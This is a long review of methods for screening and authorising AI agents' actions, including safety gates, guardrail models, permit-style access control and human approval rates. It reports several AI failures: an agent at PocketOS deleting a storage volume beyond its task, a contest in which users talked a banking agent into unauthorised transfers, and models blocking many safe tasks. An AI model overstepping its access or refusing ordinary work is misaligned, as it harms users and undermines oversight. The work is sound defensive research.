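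Experts may resist automation bias better than most people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and the studies that did find bias under those conditions found much less of it.

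This is a reason to think that *k* is higher than 10%. But a hazard analyst has to notice what is missing, whereas someone judging a recommendation has it in front of them. A closer comparison may be the building crews in Memarian and colleagues' study, who often signed safety forms without taking in their contents.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that imperfect assistants can be useful. If a person finds 80% of hazards and an AI finds 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a given hazard 0.2 × 0.3 = 6% of the time. Siddique's table starts from the same calculation, in which an engineer and a model with unrelated mistakes together find 95% of hazards. The two arguments differ over whether the engineer still searches independently after reading the model's draft.

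Supporters of drafts also expect them to give experts more time for harder questions. Liang and Sin want engineers to spend less time preparing worksheets and more time reviewing them critically. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) suggests that automating the repetitive parts may reduce engineers' mental load, but does not report this as a result.

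*Evaluation of AI-assisted HAZOP Software Tools* (Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, 2024) reviewed 18 commercial HAZOP programs and found two that used AI, one from the Norwegian company Kairos and one from the Scottish company SALUS. Users of the Kairos program said it let teams concentrate on more valuable work than data entry. Instead of a language model, it uses a model of how material flows through the plant, much like the older expert systems. The SALUS program uses a language model, and its users complained of inaccurate and invented answers.

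A draft saves an expert time only if enough of it is right. If Lee and colleagues' best figure applied to a 200-row worksheet, 126 rows would be wrong, and finding them could take more time than the draft saved. If a current model got 190 rows right, the expert could spend most of the day on questions the model hadn't considered.

In *Clever Hans in the Loop?*, Iyenghar (2025) had an expert oversee ChatGPT's risk analyses of machinery, and the results agreed completely with the reference answers. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its questioner. The agreement may likewise reflect the expert's skill rather than ChatGPT's, since an expert who corrects every mistake will reach the right answer however poor the draft was.

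An experiment could settle much of this by having engineers analyse the same system in different orders and counting the hazards they find. Siddique calls for such studies. In the meantime, trying the engineer-first order takes little time on a small job. The owner of the customer data could spend ten minutes writing down what might go wrong with the database plan before opening a model's worksheet for it. If the owner's list includes the Sunday clean-up and the worksheet doesn't, the owner has found a gap they might have missed had they read a neat, full worksheet first.

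## Systems that screen an agent's task before it runs

A hazard worksheet can stop an agent only if a person or a program acts on it. Since 2025, researchers have built several systems that turn a hazard analysis directly into a decision to allow a task, refuse it or ask for more information. The most complete one is for household robots. Research on software agents has produced more proposals than results, and most of the results concern single actions.

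### SafeGate: from a command to a contract

*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeGate, a six-stage check on commands to a robot. Its framework comes from two international standards, ISO 13482 for personal care robots and ISO 12100 for machinery, but it does not apply either in full. One of the paper's example commands is "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". The hazards and rules below illustrate how SafeGate might handle it.

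In the first stage, a language model receives the command, a description of the scene, any known facts about the person and a list of the robot's capabilities. It looks for four types of hazard at three levels, which makes 12 cells:

| Level | Physical | Psychological | Operational | Consequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | The coffee scalds someone | The robot startles the person it serves | The robot's grip is too weak for a full cup | Someone knocks the cup over later |
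| Scene | The robot hits a toy on the floor and spills the coffee | The robot wakes a guest | The robot can't tell which cup has coffee in it | The only free surface is next to a laptop |
| Person | The daughter is too young to hold a hot cup | The daughter is afraid of the robot | The robot doesn't know which person is the daughter | The daughter gives the cup to a younger child |

Much like HAZOP's guide words, the cells make the model consider every combination, but the model still has to identify the hazard. For the bottom row, the prompt instructs the model to flag missing facts instead of assuming they are harmless. This matters here because the word "daughter" doesn't indicate whether she is a child or an adult.

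The second stage matches each hazard with a template from a human-written library, or leaves it unmatched if no template fits. A template for hot drinks might require a lid on the container before it comes near a person, and SafeGate would fill in "coffee cup" for the container and "daughter" for the person.

In the third stage, ordinary code makes the decision. It goes through these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

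1. Reject the command if nothing can prevent a severe hazard, as when someone tells the robot to throw a knife at a person.
2. Defer if it is unclear whether a severe hazard is preventable.
3. Defer if a hazard has no template.
4. Defer if a missing fact is critical to the decision.
5. Defer if the model has found a hazard of the highest severity but is unsure about it.
6. Otherwise, authorise the command.

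Rule 4 should apply to the coffee command, and SafeGate would request the daughter's age. If she is 33, SafeGate runs the analysis again with this fact and can authorise the command. If she is two, it may find no safeguard good enough and reject the command. A deferral under rule 3 takes more work to resolve, because somebody has to write a new template.

As in the STPA tool by Tetteh and colleagues, the language model fills in a structure set by code. If the model never lists a hazard, rules 1 to 5 do not apply, and rule 6 authorises the command.

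After authorising a command, SafeGate combines the conditions from all the matching templates into a contract with three parts. The same format would suit the plan to free space on the database server:

| Part of the contract | When it applies | Coffee | Database plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | Must be true at every point | No small child is within a metre of the hot cup | Every selected record is on the server or in the archive |
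| Guard | Must be true before a particular action | The cup has a lid before the robot hands it over | The copy has passed the check before the agent deletes anything |
| Abort condition | Must never become true | Someone is within half a metre of the moving robot | The agent has deleted more records than the list contains |

In the fifth stage, a planner receives the contract as instructions and writes a plan. SafeGate then simulates the plan, much as CHECKOP simulated operating procedures for chemical plants. It keeps track of where the robot, objects and people are, which objects are hot or sealed, and which doors are open. If sᵢ is the state after action aᵢ, the plan passes when:

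- every state sᵢ satisfies all the invariants,
- the state sᵢ₋₁ satisfies every guard that applies to aᵢ, and
- no state sᵢ meets an abort condition.

A plan that hands over the coffee without a lid fails at that step, and the planner tries to repair it. After a set number of failed repairs, SafeGate rejects the task.

The sixth stage repeats these checks while the robot works, using observations of the real scene. Any violation stops the robot, and the planner cannot restart it.

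The request at PocketOS contained little that the first three stages would have flagged. The last stage might have helped, but only if someone had made a failed credential an abort condition.

### Results on 230 commands

Obi and colleagues tested the first three stages on 230 synthetic tasks. Of these, 100 were unsafe, 83 were safe and, judging by the published percentages, about 46 were ambiguous. The right response to an ambiguous task was to ask for more information. They compared SafeGate with plain GPT-4o, plain Gemini 2.5 Flash and two rule-based systems, SELP and RoboGuard, which cannot defer. In the table, a deferral counts as a block because the task doesn't run.

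| System | Unsafe tasks passed (of 100) | Safe tasks blocked (of 83) | Ambiguous tasks deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0 | 6 | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 40 | 91.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 73 | 71.7% |
| SELP | 26 | 12 | – |
| RoboGuard | 39 | 21 | – |

SafeGate ran on GPT-4o, so the first two rows compare the same model with and without the added structure. Both versions stopped every unsafe task, but the structure cut the number of blocked safe tasks from 40 to 6. Plain GPT-4o had deferred on commands as routine as fetching a towel from a shelf.

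SafeGate did worse than plain GPT-4o on the 46 ambiguous tasks, where deferring was the correct answer by the benchmark's labels. SafeGate deferred on about 13 of them, and plain GPT-4o on about 42. Obi and colleagues think that SafeGate resolved some of the others through structured reasoning, but they don't report how many of the remaining 33 it authorised and how many it rejected. The structure seems to have made GPT-4o better at recognising clearly safe tasks but less inclined to ask questions. The second effect is worrying because many real requests are ambiguous. Someone might ask an agent to "free some space on the server", for example, without saying which data it can delete.

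SafeGate's perfect score on the 100 unsafe tasks is also compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%, even if the tasks are typical of what people ask robots to do. At that rate, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of letting none of them through. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 unsafe tasks without a miss.

Another difficulty is that more than half of the clearly labelled tasks were unsafe, whereas in a home or an office nearly all requests are presumably safe. Suppose one task in 1,000 is unsafe. Among 10,000 tasks, 10 are unsafe and 9,990 are safe. If SafeGate catches all 10 and blocks safe tasks at the same rate as in the test, the number of safe tasks it blocks is:

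9,990 × 6 ÷ 83 ≈ 720

Only about one in 73 of the tasks SafeGate blocked would be unsafe, compared with 100 out of 106 in the test. Plain GPT-4o would block about 4,800 safe tasks, making it useless for most purposes. SafeGate would block 720, which may be tolerable because four of its six mistaken blocks in the test were questions and two were refusals. But somebody would have to answer nearly 500 unnecessary questions, and might stop reading them carefully after a few dozen.

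There is much less evidence for the later stages. In a simulator, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous scenarios, while RoboGuard authorised 28. SELP authorised all ten scenarios in which the command left out a critical fact. The test included no safe scenarios, so a system that refused everything would have matched SafeGate. Obi and colleagues tested the contracts and runtime checks on a real robot but describe the results only qualitatively.

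They also wrote the first templates themselves. The rule-based systems were partly at a disadvantage, since SELP, for example, assumes the command is safe when it checks a plan. A fairer test would use commands from people who had never seen the templates. It would also use newer models, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash are well behind the best models of late 2026.

### Two earlier systems

A year before SafeGate, the same group tested a simpler filter in *SafePlan* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2025). Language models judged each command in three layers: whether the command breaks the law or social values, whether it breaks an organisation's rules, and whether it could harm a particular person. Each layer labels the command forbidden or permissible, with permissible as the default.

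They used 621 tasks, of which 494 were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, the models accepted every safe task and most of the unsafe ones:

| Model | Unsafe tasks accepted: ordinary prompt | Unsafe tasks accepted: SafePlan | Safe tasks accepted: SafePlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 61% | 7% | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 6% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86% | 8% | 57% |

SafePlan stopped most of the unsafe tasks but refused between 29% and 43% of the safe ones. It also did worse on tasks where the robot assisted a person. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 29% of unsafe tasks of this kind, compared with 5% of those that involved handling objects. Whether help is dangerous often depends on the person receiving it, and a short command may not describe that person.

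GPT-4o accepted 74% of unsafe tasks in this test with an ordinary prompt, but none in the SafeGate test. The tasks and prompts differed, so the gap could have several causes. One possible cause is that the SafeGate test let GPT-4o ask for more information. A model that can only accept or refuse may accept a doubtful task.

SAFER examines the plan instead of the command. In *Safety Aware Task Planning via Large Language Models in Robotics*, Khan, Andrev and colleagues (2025) had one language model write a plan for a team of robots and a second look for hazards in it. The first model then revised the plan using the second's comments. Typical faults included a drone landing on a counter where a robot arm was still working, and an arm picking something up but never putting it down.

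On 40 tasks, SAFER reduced safety violations by 47% with GPT-4o and by 77.5% with DeepSeek-R1. The second figure overstates the effect of the audit because Khan and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 using SAFER to GPT-4o without it, so some of the improvement may come from the stronger model. Both percentages imply a starting point of roughly 35 violations per task, so about 18 remained with GPT-4o and 8 with DeepSeek-R1, which is probably still too many for a reviewer to approve a plan.

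Those counts came from another language model, which scored each plan against 15 criteria. Some of the violations it counted may be trivial or imaginary, and it may have missed others. SAFER's results are therefore better evidence that a second model changes plans in the intended direction than that the final plans are safe.

### Requests that no list of functions covers

A traditional hazard analysis starts from a list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and lists the hazards of each. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *ARGOS* that this cannot work for robots that take orders in ordinary language, because people can ask for anything and a task doesn't exist until someone asks for it. Hazards also depend on how functions are combined. The list may have sensible entries for "carry soup" and "move near a child" but none for doing both at once.

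Their remedy is to list the properties of things instead of the functions of the robot. ARGOS picks out the important elements of a request and looks up each one's physical properties in a set of rules written by experts. A child moves suddenly and unpredictably, for instance, and a delivery has to stay steady. A language model then works out how these properties could interact, taking up to three elements at a time. With *n* elements, the number of combinations is:

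*n* + *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 + *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) ÷ 6

Six elements give 41 combinations, which is manageable. Twenty give 1,350.

ARGOS found that when a robot carries hot soup past a playing child, its emergency stop could injure the child. If the child runs in front of the robot, the sudden stop spills the soup and scalds the child. ARGOS therefore proposed limiting how sharply the robot brakes when it is carrying something hot. SafeGate is open to the same criticism because it responds to every violation by stopping immediately. Stopping an agent halfway through a deletion could leave a database with invoices that belong to no customer, so a contract should specify a safe way to stop.

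Chen and colleagues turned 48 starting situations into 365 hazard scenarios. Three human reviewers scored a sample without knowing which method produced each scenario. ARGOS averaged 7.3 out of 10 for finding rare or hidden risks, compared with 6.4 for a plain prompt and 5.3 for a prompt that told the model to reason through the physics step by step. The reviewers called some of the step-by-step output "Correct Nonsense". In one case, it repeated the risk of slipping six times.

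A language model scored the same scenarios about 1.5 points higher on average and slightly favored the step-by-step output over the plain prompt's. This is another reason to be careful with SAFER's figures, since a model judging safety may give higher scores to text that looks thorough.

The scores measure how plausible and unusual the scenarios are, not what share of real hazards ARGOS finds. Chen and colleagues see ARGOS as an assistant for experts, who also have to write its rules. It doesn't decide whether a task should go ahead.

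Still, listing properties seems promising for software agents. Suppose a company's rules list the archive as erasing anything older than seven years, and the request concerns records that old. A program that combines these two properties would find the Sunday clean-up problem even if nobody had imagined this particular plan.

### Hazards in ordinary household plans

Benchmarks for household robots show why a harmless request isn't enough to make a plan safe. Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Benchmarking and Aligning Task-Planning Safety in LLM-Based Embodied Agents*, built a set of 2,027 everyday tasks that cover eight types of hazard. In one example, an agent cooks a meal as requested and leaves the stove on. In another, it cleans the floor and leaves it wet. Their test for a plan of n actions has two parts:

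plan is safe = (every action aᵢ is safe in state sᵢ₋₁) and (the final state sₙ is safe)

The second part catches the stove, because each action on the way to the meal was acceptable.

They began by watching agents fail instead of asking people to imagine failures. Some agents took food out of a refrigerator and left the door open, which people assume no one would do. Human experience may be a poor guide to this sort of mistake because people rarely make it. A team doing a job safety analysis of an agent's plan could overlook such mistakes for the same reason.

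Huang and colleagues found language models unreliable as judges, so they scored the plans with a program that uses fixed links between actions, objects and hazards. The program gives consistent answers but can detect only hazards somebody has entered. It also checks nothing after the final state, so in the database example it would miss the archive's Sunday clean-up.

*SafeMind* (2025) sorts the 5,558 samples in its benchmark by where a plan can go wrong. Some commands are dangerous in themselves, such as pouring hot water near a dog. Others become dangerous because of the scene, such as turning on a microwave when a cat is inside. A further 498 samples give the agent several tasks that are safe only in the right order. For example, it should fill a pot with water before turning on the stove, even if the request mentions the stove first. The remaining samples state a safety requirement, such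 as adding the oil within two steps of switching on the stove, and test whether the agent meets it.

Many of the samples come in safe and unsafe pairs, so an agent can't score well by refusing everything. For the scene hazards, the benchmark also measures how often the agent avoids the harm and still completes the job, by taking the cat out first. The SafeGate simulations had no such measure. However, a language model does the scoring, which has the drawbacks that Huang and colleagues wanted to avoid.

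### Deriving rules for software tools

The published proposal for software agents that most resembles an industrial hazard analysis is based on STPA. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar agent with three tools, which list events, update them and send emails. A user adds a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues to explain, mentioning what the appointment is for. Each tool call works as intended, but in combination they disclose the user's private health information.

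The analysis starts with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. The other people at the meeting value prompt notice, so a late email is a loss too. The analysts ask what the agent could do to cause each loss, write a requirement to prevent it, then turn the requirement into a rule that a program can enforce. One rule is that no email may contain details that should be kept private from its recipient. Another is that the agent must email every participant immediately after each change to an event.

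The rules fall into four tiers, which would also suit the database plan:

| Tier | Calendar agent | Database plan |
|---|---|---|
| Always block | Private details in an email to someone else | Customers' details in the email to finance |
| Always require | One email to each participant after a change | A check of the copy before any deletion |
| Allow without asking | The first email about a change | Listing the tables by size |
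| Ask a person | Including private details on purpose | Deleting the originals |

A program outside the agent would check every tool call against these rules, so the agent could not decide to ignore them. People would have to answer questions only about actions that could cause a real loss.

For this to work, the program needs information about which data are private and which tools can change things. Doshi and colleagues propose labeling every tool with what it can do, how confidential its data are and how far its output can be trusted, but the rule would fail if a label were wrong.

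Doshi and colleagues checked their proposal with a mathematical model in Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of events up to a set length. Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the model left out the rules, but found none when it included them, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The rules therefore work in the model, but nobody has yet built a running system or measured whether the analysis finds the hazards that matter. Doshi and colleagues limit the proposal to agents with a narrow job because they think it is too hard to state precise requirements for an agent that does everything.

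Turning requirements into formal rules is also a weak point. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which only 25% to 34% of language models' translations from English into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. A rule with the wrong meaning could be worse than no rule, because the program would enforce it exactly as written and people would trust it.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) builds hand-written rules into the tools used by simulated airline, car and medical agents. The airline's original cancellation tool needs only a ticket number, so an agent could cancel a stranger's ticket. The new version also requires the customer's identity and checks that the ticket belongs to them. Six of the airline's 16 tools and six of the eight medical tools needed extra inputs for such checks. In the hierarchy of controls, these checks are an engineering safeguard.

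### Rules that learn from past runs

Hand-written rules tend to be either too strict or too loose. A rule that blocks every deletion will stop an agent from clearing temporary files, and one that blocks a particular delete command will miss other ways to delete something. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts such rules using records of past runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe.

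AutoSpec applies the current rules to the records and collects the mistakes. It then looks for features that separate the dangerous runs it missed from the harmless ones it blocked, and edits the rules accordingly. It keeps the best edit if it improves the rules, then repeats the process. In one example, the starting rule blocks all network connections. This blocks nine harmless scripts that install software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for them. It then finds a script that stole credentials in a way the rule did not catch, and adds a second rule for any program that reads credentials and contacts an outside server.

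Ma and colleagues had 191 records of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. The starting rules were ones that experts had written for an earlier system:

| Type of agent | Rules | False alarms | Unsafe runs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Experts' original | 31 | 1 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 2 | 0 |
| Household | Experts' original | 0 | 35 |
| Household | AutoSpec | 4 | 3 |

The household figures are probably too favourable. Ma and colleagues say they tested the rules on separate records, but the counts add up to all 52 unsafe household runs in the collection, including any that AutoSpec learned from. A different test set aside 30% of the records, so it better indicates how the rules perform on new tasks. In that test, they missed about 8% of the unsafe code runs and 11% of the unsafe household runs. These are still good results for rules that people can read and correct.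 Ten practitioners rated the rules much easier to modify than the decisions of a language model that had seen the same kind of examples.

Most of the code records contain only one or two events, so AutoSpec has mainly learned to judge single actions. It also needs a similar run that somebody has already labelled unsafe. It could learn from PocketOS that deleting a storage volume is dangerous, but only after an agent had done it. A company still needs another method to anticipate hazards that have no precedent.

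### Guardrail models for plans and single actions

A guardrail model is a language model trained to judge whether an agent's actions are safe. Some judge a complete plan, and others judge each tool call just before it runs.

Testing the first type requires plans with known hazards, which are hard to collect. Pre-Ex-Bench, a 2025 benchmark that *TRACE* (2026) describes, uses synthetic plans instead. A program generates harmless plans, inserts a risk of a chosen type and difficulty into some of them, and filters out the unconvincing ones. Because the program inserts the risks, testers know which plans contain one and of what type. They can therefore run large tests and see which types of risk a guardrail misses.

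But inserted risks may differ from those that arise on their own. If someone adds a step that emails the customer list to a stranger, that step is visibly wrong. All six steps of the database plan look reasonable, and the danger comes from an ambiguous date and a program the plan never mentions. A guardrail could do well on inserted risks and still approve the database plan.

*StepGuard* (2026) compares guardrails on both single steps and complete runs. Guardrails designed to catch harmful text generally did poorly with agents, particularly when the danger depended on several steps. Those designed for agents did better on some tests of complete runs, but the improvement didn't always carry over to single steps. StepGuard's own model classified about 83% of complete runs and 85% of single steps correctly. Judging a plan beforehand is probably harder than judging a complete run, because the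 plan doesn't yet include the results of each action.

Checklists, which resemble the industrial methods more closely, have not done well in this setting. *ToolSafe* (2026) compares its guardrail model, which judges each tool call, with AGrail, which writes a checklist for the task and works through it. AGrail was substantially less accurate and took about eight times as long. However, AGrail was built for agents in particular fields, and this test covered general ones. The extra time may also be acceptable before a permanent deletion, though not before every database query.

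In *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a computer can label an action as allowed, unsafe or unrelated to the task. If it blocks the action, it returns the reason to the agent, which then proposes another action. The "unrelated" label would be useful in a case like PocketOS, where a guardrail with no information about the storage volume might still have flagged its deletion as unrelated to the task.

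Some guardrails also try to predict what an action will lead to before allowing it, as a hazard analysis should. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) found that relying more on predictions did not steadily improve safety. The benefit varied between models and settings, agents sometimes completed fewer tasks, and the checks cost much more to run.

### No direct trial of the industrial methods

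Nobody seems to have published a trial of job safety analysis or HAZOP on software agents' plans, though some work comes close. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) generates risk scenarios for 2,078 computer-based job tasks in 20 industries, covering the agent, the people who work with it and the wider effects. It is like a job hazard analysis for handing work to agents, but it describes the risks of types of task and doesn't screen individual plans. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes HAZOP in a catalogue of strategies for systems built on language models but doesn't test it.

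*LM-DSB* (2026) uses the three steps of job hazard analysis to organise a team of AI agents, rather than to screen their tasks. The team writes daily safety bulletins for building sites. One agent splits up the work, another finds the hazards and a third writes the preventive advice.

Earlier trials of permits are harder to rule out, because researchers may have tested parts of a permit system under other names. Temporary credentials, access limits and requests for confirmation all correspond to entries on a permit. A trial of the complete system would have to combine these with suspension, handover and hand-back.

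A direct trial of JSA and HAZOP looks feasible. Researchers could take several hundred plans, including some with hazards that had caused harm when agents ran them in a copy of a real system. Reviewers would screen the plans using a JSA worksheet, HAZOP guide words or a simple request to list the hazards. The researchers would record the hazards found, the false alarms and the time taken. If one method catches 80% of the hazardous plans and another catches 70%, the trial would need about 290 hazardous plans per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would also need many safe plans, because a method that flags every plan would catch every hazardous one.

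## Approving an agent's plan and holding the agent to it

Access control, the branch of computer security that governs who may use which data and tools, already provides many parts of a permit-to-work system for AI agents. It is harder with agents than with ordinary programs because an agent chooses its own route to a goal, so whoever grants access may not know which tools it will use or in what order. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) reports that experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third in importance among AI security priorities. One author co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

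### Which parts of a permit exist

Two recent reviews cover most of this work. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey the mechanisms that researchers have proposed since 2024. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined 21 proposed systems that let users set an agent's permissions, and also tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The table compares what they found with the parts of an industrial permit:

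| Part of the permit | What exists for agents | What is rare or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Named approver | A credential that ties the agent to a person, and a prompt asking that person to approve an action | Approval by someone other than the person who wants the job done |
| Defined scope | Limits on tools, inputs, files, recipients and amounts | Assurance that every program involved enforces the same limits |
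| Expiry | Credentials that last for one session | A time limit that matches the job |
| Withdrawn access | Isolated environments, and programs that hold credentials on the agent's behalf | A way for users to take back a permission |
| Conflict check | Shared limits for agents working on the same task | A record of other jobs that affect the same data |
| Hand-back | Logs of what the agent did | An inspection before somebody closes the job |

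Scope has received the most attention, but a limit can disappear between the approval and the action. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The system records this correctly, then issues the agent a general credential for sending email. The mail service checks that the credential is valid and would deliver anything to anyone. To prevent this, the following has to hold:

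effects that the credentials and checks allow ⊆ effects that the person approved

The permit for deleting old customer records fails this test. Its scope is a list of 18,400 records, but the agent's temporary account can delete any record in the customer table. A stricter arrangement would give the agent no account that can delete records. A separate program would hold the credential and carry out only the requested deletions that are on the list.

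Only six of the 21 systems clearly let users change or revoke permissions after setting them, and two of those six allow it only between sessions. Commercial agents did better overall, but when Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, in the early summer of 2026, they found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder. Reopening an old session also restored its old permissions.

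Zhou and Zhang describe a conflict in which an agent with permission to buy one item passes the job to two other agents, each with permission to buy one, and the user ends up with two. A central record can prevent this if each agent has to check it and reserve the item, in a single step, before buying. But this works only among agents that share a limit. The archive's Sunday clean-up has its own permission and would not need to reserve anything, so the two jobs would not refer to each other, like the two permits on Piper Alpha.

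Hand-back is difficult when nobody knows whether an action took place. If a purchase request times out, the shop may already have processed it, and trying again could buy the item twice. Revoking the agent's permission blocks a second attempt but doesn't show whether the first went through. Zhou and Zhang recommend keeping the request on record, with its outcome marked as unknown, until the shop confirms what happened. In the database plan, repeating a deletion from a fixed list does no harm, but repeating step 6 sends the finance team a second report.

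### Checking each call with fixed rules

Deterministic pre-action authorisation means that ordinary code compares each tool call with written rules before the call runs. The same call under the same rules always gets the same answer, because no language model takes part in the decision. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, presents a version called the Open Agent Passport. The "passport" is a signed record of what an agent may do and within what limits. When the agent makes a tool call, the surrounding software holds it and runs these checks in order:

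1. If the passport is not active, deny the call.
2. If the passport does not list this type of action, deny it.
3. If no set of rules covers this type of action, deny it.
4. If the rules demand stronger proof of identity than the agent has, deny it.
5. If the call breaks any rule, such as a spending limit, deny it.
6. If the passport requires a person's approval, refer the call to a person.
7. Otherwise, allow it.

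The code signs and logs every decision. The median decision took 53 milliseconds, not counting network latency.

Uchibeke tested the system in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, which had permissive rules, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. The model declined to request a transfer in about a quarter of the attempts, and the rules blocked almost none of the rest. At the hardest level, all 879 attempts failed and the $5,000 prize went unclaimed.

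The contest is good evidence that persuading a model does not change what code outside the model allows. It provides much less evidence about whether rules can tell a proper transfer from an improper one. According to Uchibeke, the passport at the hardest level listed no permitted actions and had a transfer limit of zero, so a customer paying a genuine bill would have been blocked too. A more informative test would mix legitimate and fraudulent requests, then count how many legitimate ones were blocked and how many fraudulent ones were allowed. Uchibeke also founded the company that develops the system.

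The system has limits that would matter for the database plan. It judges each call separately, so if the agent deletes records in batches of 100, a limit of 100 records per call would allow the 184 batches it needs but would not stop a 185th. A draft of the next version adds running totals. The rules also do not cover side effects of a permitted action, such as invoices being deleted along with their customers. The specification includes the sixth check, which refers a call to a person, but the software does not yet implement it.

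At PocketOS, a passport for work in staging would presumably not have listed deleting storage volumes, so the second check would have stopped the agent. This assumes the software recognised the action. If an agent has a general tool for running commands, the check may register only a permitted command unless a rule inspects the command's contents.

### A scheme in use at research centres

Thareja, Rynge and colleagues (2026), in *Pegasus AI Studio*, describe a system in which AI agents help scientists build and run large computations on shared computers. It has three levels of autonomy:

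- At **assist**, the agent answers questions and proposes changes, and the user makes them.
- At **approve**, which is the default, the agent makes changes and runs commands, but needs the user's confirmation for riskier actions.
- At **autopilot**, the agent acts without confirmation.

At the default level, the agent can read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because files there can include the agent's own permission settings. It must also ask before submitting any computation to the shared machines, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

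The agent works under the user's own account, so each job it submits is tied to a named person, and it can do nothing that the user could not. This makes it clear who is responsible but is less effective at limiting damage, because a scientist's account usually allows far more than one job requires, whereas an industrial permit covers only the job.

In one case, a computation to reconstruct images of a black hole failed twice because software packages were missing. The agent diagnosed the fault, rebuilt the packages with the user's approval and resubmitted the job, which finished without errors. Thareja and colleagues present such cases as evidence that the parts work as designed. They have not tested whether users refuse dangerous submissions, and they have not moved any type of action to autopilot because they first want evidence that agents can perform an action reliably without correction.

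### How carefully people approve

In all of these schemes, a person eventually has to answer a question. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required the user's approval by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%.

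A careful reviewer would approve 97 requests in 100 if 97 were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command that would not run even if the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode, in which a language model reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

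Anthropic was making the case for its own product. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, so developers protecting their own systems may do better. But low stakes don't easily explain why the share of dangerous commands that testers refused fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers also added little to auto mode's review. As with a second HAZOP team, they tended to miss the same things as the first reviewer. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through. At their usual rate, the testers would have caught about 16 of these, but they caught 6. Together, the testers and auto mode stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than auto mode alone.

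Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when short of time. Building crews have similar habits when they sign safety forms.

Poor approval prompts make this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing problems with files, and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run everything without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to decide. Prompts tend to show a command instead of its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever is in that script.

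### Asking fewer questions

If the agent copies and deletes the 18,400 customer records in batches of 100, the database plan takes about 370 tool calls. Asking a person to approve every call would almost guarantee that nobody reads the requests.

One remedy is to group them. A single approval could cover all 184 deletion batches, since they carry out one decision. Zhou and Zhang suggest reusing an approval for as long as its conditions hold. The person then has no chance to step in at batch 90, so the conditions must include when to stop the job, for instance if a record has changed since the check. Groups also tend to grow. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) warns that "always allow" choices silently widen what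 an agent can do.

Another remedy is to ask only about irreversible actions. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by whether they are reversible and how much damage they could do. It blocks forbidden actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. For the database plan, a person might need to approve only two actions, permanently erasing the records and emailing the finance team.

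Sorting an action wrongly can cause damage. Railway gave people time to undo a volume's deletion but gave the agent none, so the label "delete volume" didn't show whether the action was reversible. Copying customer records to the archive can't be undone once the wrong people have read them, though it looks reversible because someone can delete the copy. The worst error in the plan may also come from a step that looks harmless. Selecting the wrong customers changes nothing by itself, so the gate would let it pass, and the person asked about the erasure three steps later would have to notice the mistake.

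Even if each agent asks only two questions a day, an employee supervising 100 agents has 200 decisions to make each day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) considers it crucial to establish how many agents an expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. It also calls for stricter checks on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database.

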